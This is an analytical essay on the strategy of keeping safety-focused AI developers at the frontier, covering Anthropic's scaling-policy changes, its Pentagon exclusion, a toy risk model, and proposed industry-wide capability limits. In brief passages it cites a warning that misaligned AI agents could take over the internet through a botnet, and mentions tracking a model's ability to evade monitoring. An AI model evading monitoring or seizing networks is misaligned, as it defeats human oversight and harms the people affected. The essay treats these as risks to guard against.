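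## Does it still make sense to rely on safety-minded companies at the frontier?

The frontier-presence strategy is meant to reduce AI risk by keeping safety-focused developers among the leaders. It has done some good, because other companies and lawmakers can use a developer's research and rules even if that developer later falls behind. But it is too fragile to rely on alone. A company can lose its place at the frontier, or keep it by dropping the commitments that justified being there. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic's place, and Anthropic gave up its best-known safety pledge, apparently for unrelated reasons.

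### The argument for staying in front

Anthropic made the main early statement of the strategy in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that safety researchers need the largest models because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, some safety methods don't work on small models, and researchers have to see how a method changes as models grow. It also argued that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it. Anthropic added in a footnote that paying to use another company's model isn't enough, because researchers who study a model's inner workings or retrain it need to work where it is built.

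What Anthropic should do with its position depends on how hard AI safety turns out to be. If it is easy, Anthropic makes little difference. If it is difficult but possible, Anthropic should find safe training methods and spread them. If it is practically impossible, the reason for Anthropic to build frontier models is to gather evidence that proves this and "sound the alarm", so that the world stops building them.

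Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds an argument about competition, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When new employees tell him they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account, and the companies may have had other reasons for their interest. There is better evidence that safety practices spread in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, which notes that companies' voluntary safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

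The strategy is therefore for a developer to stay near the frontier, do safety research there, set norms that others copy, and use what it learns to inform policy.

### Do such companies speed up the race?

An old objection is that one more well-funded competitor makes everybody go faster. Anthropic acknowledged this danger in 2023. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing it only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

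Critics doubted that such restraint would last. In his notes on the 2023 statement, the researcher Andy Matuschak complained that Anthropic hadn't discussed incentives, even though its founders, funders and staff would all have strong reasons to accelerate. He also asked why other labs would pay attention to its safety work.

He was largely right about the incentives. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing the frontier. People can dispute what anyone promised, but by September 2026 the company was winning the race, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Mowshowitz also interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that its business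 plan depends on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), and that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He replies that many organisations can build powerful AI, so the risk depends on how carefully they do it. He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get there first. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. Building carefully won't help much if safety is close to impossible.

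Even if safety is achievable, the reply works only if Anthropic's safety work reduces risk by more than its presence increases it by speeding up the field. If that acceleration raised the total risk by a fifth, the safety work would have to cut the higher risk by at least a sixth to cancel the increase (1.2 × 5/6 = 1). Nobody has measured either effect. Google and OpenAI would probably have raced each other anyway, so Anthropic may have added little speed at first. A small effect is harder to believe now that Anthropic is the company they have to catch.

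The possibility of exclusion weakens the case for relying on safety-minded companies at the frontier. Such a company speeds up the field as soon as it becomes competitive, but much of the promised benefit comes later, when models become dangerous and a careful developer is supposed to handle them well. If the company is excluded just before then, its rivals will still be moving at the faster pace it encouraged.

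### What exclusion breaks

| Step | Effect of losing the frontier | What is left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay near the front | Ends if the company loses its compute, or most of its customers, for long enough | Staff, money and older models |
| Do safety research | Stops on new models | Published methods and work on older models |
| Set norms | Rivals learn that a practice can cost a company its business | Rules already written into law |
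| Inform policy | The company has less recent evidence, and perhaps less access to officials | Testimony and public statements |

The exclusions of 2026 did only some of this damage. Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business but kept its position at the frontier and its research. The June export order came closer to taking these away, because it barred the company's foreign employees from its two best models. Such an order can interrupt safety research even if it lasts only a few weeks.

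The effect on norms is mixed. Rivals accepted the military terms that Anthropic had refused, but they also saw it keep two limits under heavy pressure and continue to grow. If Amodei is right about how recruits influence other companies, a developer that has been penalized for its principles might attract more of the people who care about them.

Exclusion would do the most harm if making AI safe proved nearly impossible. Anthropic would then have to persuade governments to stop AI development, but without frontier models it would have only outdated evidence. Officials could also dismiss Anthropic's warning as an attempt to hold back competitors that had overtaken the company.

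### Did Anthropic keep its place by giving up its commitments?

In 2023 Anthropic said it would publish commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It published them that September in its Responsible Scaling Policy. As GovAI explains, the policy set out levels of capability and the protections each required. If Anthropic couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

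Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

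The new version also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, along with rules for outside experts to review those reports. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

The policy took effect on the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, but this was probably a coincidence. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change "for about a year". He therefore began well before Anthropic signed its Pentagon agreement in July 2025, and the dispute over that agreement came later. Hegseth's only known demand was that Anthropic remove the usage limits. Anthropic says that competition mattered, but competition is a different kind of outside pressure from exclusion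 by a government or supplier.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Karnofsky points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when other developers made no similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A LessWrong commenter on his post quoted an earlier description of such commitments, in which a developer would delay "if needed", and thought it odd to read this as "unless others don't". Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. He also notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them.

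Whoever is right about the promise, relying on safety-minded companies now offers less protection. Anthropic no longer promises to stop when its rivals are racing ahead, which is when a developer is most tempted to skip safety work.

That same week, Anthropic refused to drop its two usage limits. Part of the explanation may be that it would have lost its lead by pausing, while the usage limits seemed to put only a small military contract at risk. The frontier-presence strategy makes this kind of choice likely, because if all the good a company does depends on staying in front, its managers can justify dropping any commitment that might make it fall behind. But the strategy can't fully explain Anthropic's behaviour, because the company also kept the limits after Hegseth announced a boycott that could have ruined it.

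Its commitments have changed further since then. The policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, soon after Anthropic promised the Commerce Department closer cooperation on future models. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to admitting "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like an employee's who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic has since begun working with some. They could make it harder for the company to break a promise secretly, but they can't hold it to one it has openly withdrawn.

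### A simple model of the two risks

Suppose that a company has a chance h of losing the frontier in any year and a chance c of abandoning its commitments. If the two are independent and the rates never change, the chance that it avoids both for n years is

(1 − h)ⁿ (1 − c)ⁿ.

With h = 5 percent, c = 10 percent and n = 5 years, this is 0.95⁵ × 0.90⁵ = 0.774 × 0.590, or about 46 percent. Over ten years it falls to 21 percent.

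These rates are invented, so the model can't predict what will happen to Anthropic, but it is more useful for comparing remedies. Halving the risk of exclusion raises the five-year figure from 46 to 52 percent, while halving the risk of abandonment raises it to 60 percent. If abandonment is more likely than exclusion, people who support this strategy should worry about a company's governance at least as much as about its suppliers.

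The risks of losing the frontier and abandoning safety commitments are unlikely to be independent, because a threatened company can often avoid exclusion by giving up a commitment, as Hegseth invited Anthropic to do. If the two failures never happen in the same year, the chance of avoiding both is 85 percent in one year and 44 percent over five. If a company loses the frontier only in years when it also abandons its commitments, perhaps because it gives in too late, those chances are 90 and 59 percent. So, with these rates, dependence within a year can change the five-year chance only within the range of 44 to 59 percent.

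Changes in the rates over time could matter much more. As models become more powerful, governments have more reason to control them, suppliers have more reason to keep chips for themselves, and a company loses more by pausing. If h jumped to 20 percent and c to 30 percent in the fifth year alone, the chance of avoiding both would fall to 30 percent (0.855⁴ × 0.8 × 0.7). A safety-minded company might have its greatest influence in that year, by deciding whether to release a dangerous model or what to tell the government about it.

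That year may also come soon. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a badly misaligned group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). If the decisive period ends within two years, the original rates give a 73 percent chance of getting through it, but the rates would probably be higher in such a period.

In the model, each failure is also total and permanent. But Anthropic recovered from the June order in 18 days, and a company can weaken one commitment while adding another.

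### Strategies that depend less on one company

If a safety-focused developer is excluded, other developers can still use the safety methods it has published. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, but it publishes much of its safety research. Rivals are most likely to adopt methods that also improve their products. Anthropic considers reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to be safety research. The method also made chatbots more useful, and so probably sped up the race between developers. Methods that only slow a model down or cost money will spread less easily, and developing new methods still requires access to the newest models.

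Relying on several safety-minded companies would be much safer if their fates were independent. If three each had a 46 percent chance of avoiding both failures, the chance that at least one would avoid both would be 84 percent (1 − 0.543³). But three American developers would share a government, an export law and probably some suppliers. Abandonment can also spread from one company to another, since Anthropic dropped its pause pledge partly because its rivals had not made the same promise. And three such companies might speed up the race more than one would.

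Binding law deals with this problem. If every developer has to meet the same requirement, none loses business by meeting it, and the government can't easily punish a company for obeying. In November Amodei proposed a federal law that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader pacing of frontier development. A law could also ban some kinds of surveillance, which would protect Americans whichever company supplied the military.

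The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company under commercial pressure could withdraw from such an accord, as Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge.

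### Common limits for the whole industry

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that all frontier developers would share. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the model's average error, or loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely next words.

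Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though this gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there be evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

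Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

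Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, using the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They still think the limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing development.

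Kaplan's most serious objection is that the limit could make AI more dangerous by pushing companies towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

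The companies could probably settle these disagreements about measurement, but enforcing the limits is harder. Kaplan describes the limits as something each developer could adopt individually, so each could also drop them. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's version a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too dismissive, since OpenAI disclosed valuable data and asked for safeguards before each step. But neither company has said what would happen to a developer that went past a limit.

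A common limit would protect developers from exclusion only if the main rivals kept to it. The Pentagon could drop Claude because OpenAI was ready to replace it within hours. If every leading developer had refused the same use, excluding one would have gained the Pentagon nothing. But the limits proposed in November concern how capable models may become, so they would not have protected Anthropic's contract terms, and they would weaken as other developers caught up. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but also expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier.

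### The antitrust problem

Agreeing to slow down may also be illegal. Amodei wrote in a September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay. The industry's talk of slowing down has already prompted an antitrust suit.

Public support alone would be weak grounds for such a suit, because American antitrust law requires an agreement, and chief executives can publicly support the same idea without making one. A formal common limit would be much easier to attack. Customers could argue that the companies had agreed to sell worse products than they could make, and a safety motive might not be a valid defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an association's ban on competitive bidding,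 rejecting its argument that such bidding would lead to unsafe engineering.

Antitrust risk gives companies a reason to adopt limits separately, even though limits work better when they bind every company. Guidance from regulators could make safety talks between companies less risky, but it would not stop private customers from suing. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limits itself, since companies don't form a cartel by obeying a law.

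### Should governments be able to overrule private limits?

Some people think companies shouldn't set these limits at all. Karpf, who studies politics and the media, asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei was proposing to slow the race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Pentagon supporters who want elected officials to decide how the military uses AI make a similar argument, though they mostly want fewer restrictions, while Karpf wants regulation.

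The argument is strongest against an industry-wide limit. If all the leading developers agreed to stop at a certain level, they would also be deciding how good the country's cyber defences could be. Voters didn't choose the executives of these companies and can't remove them. A democratic government should be able to overrule such an agreement or impose a stricter one.

If Anthropic refuses a contract, the Pentagon can buy what it wants from another company, so it has less need to overrule Anthropic by forcing or punishing it. Some limits also protect citizens from their own government, and a limit on the surveillance of Americans would do little to protect them if the officials who wanted the surveillance could cancel it. Congress could still override a company's limit by passing a law, after public debate and subject to court review, but Hegseth's boycott was not based on such a law.
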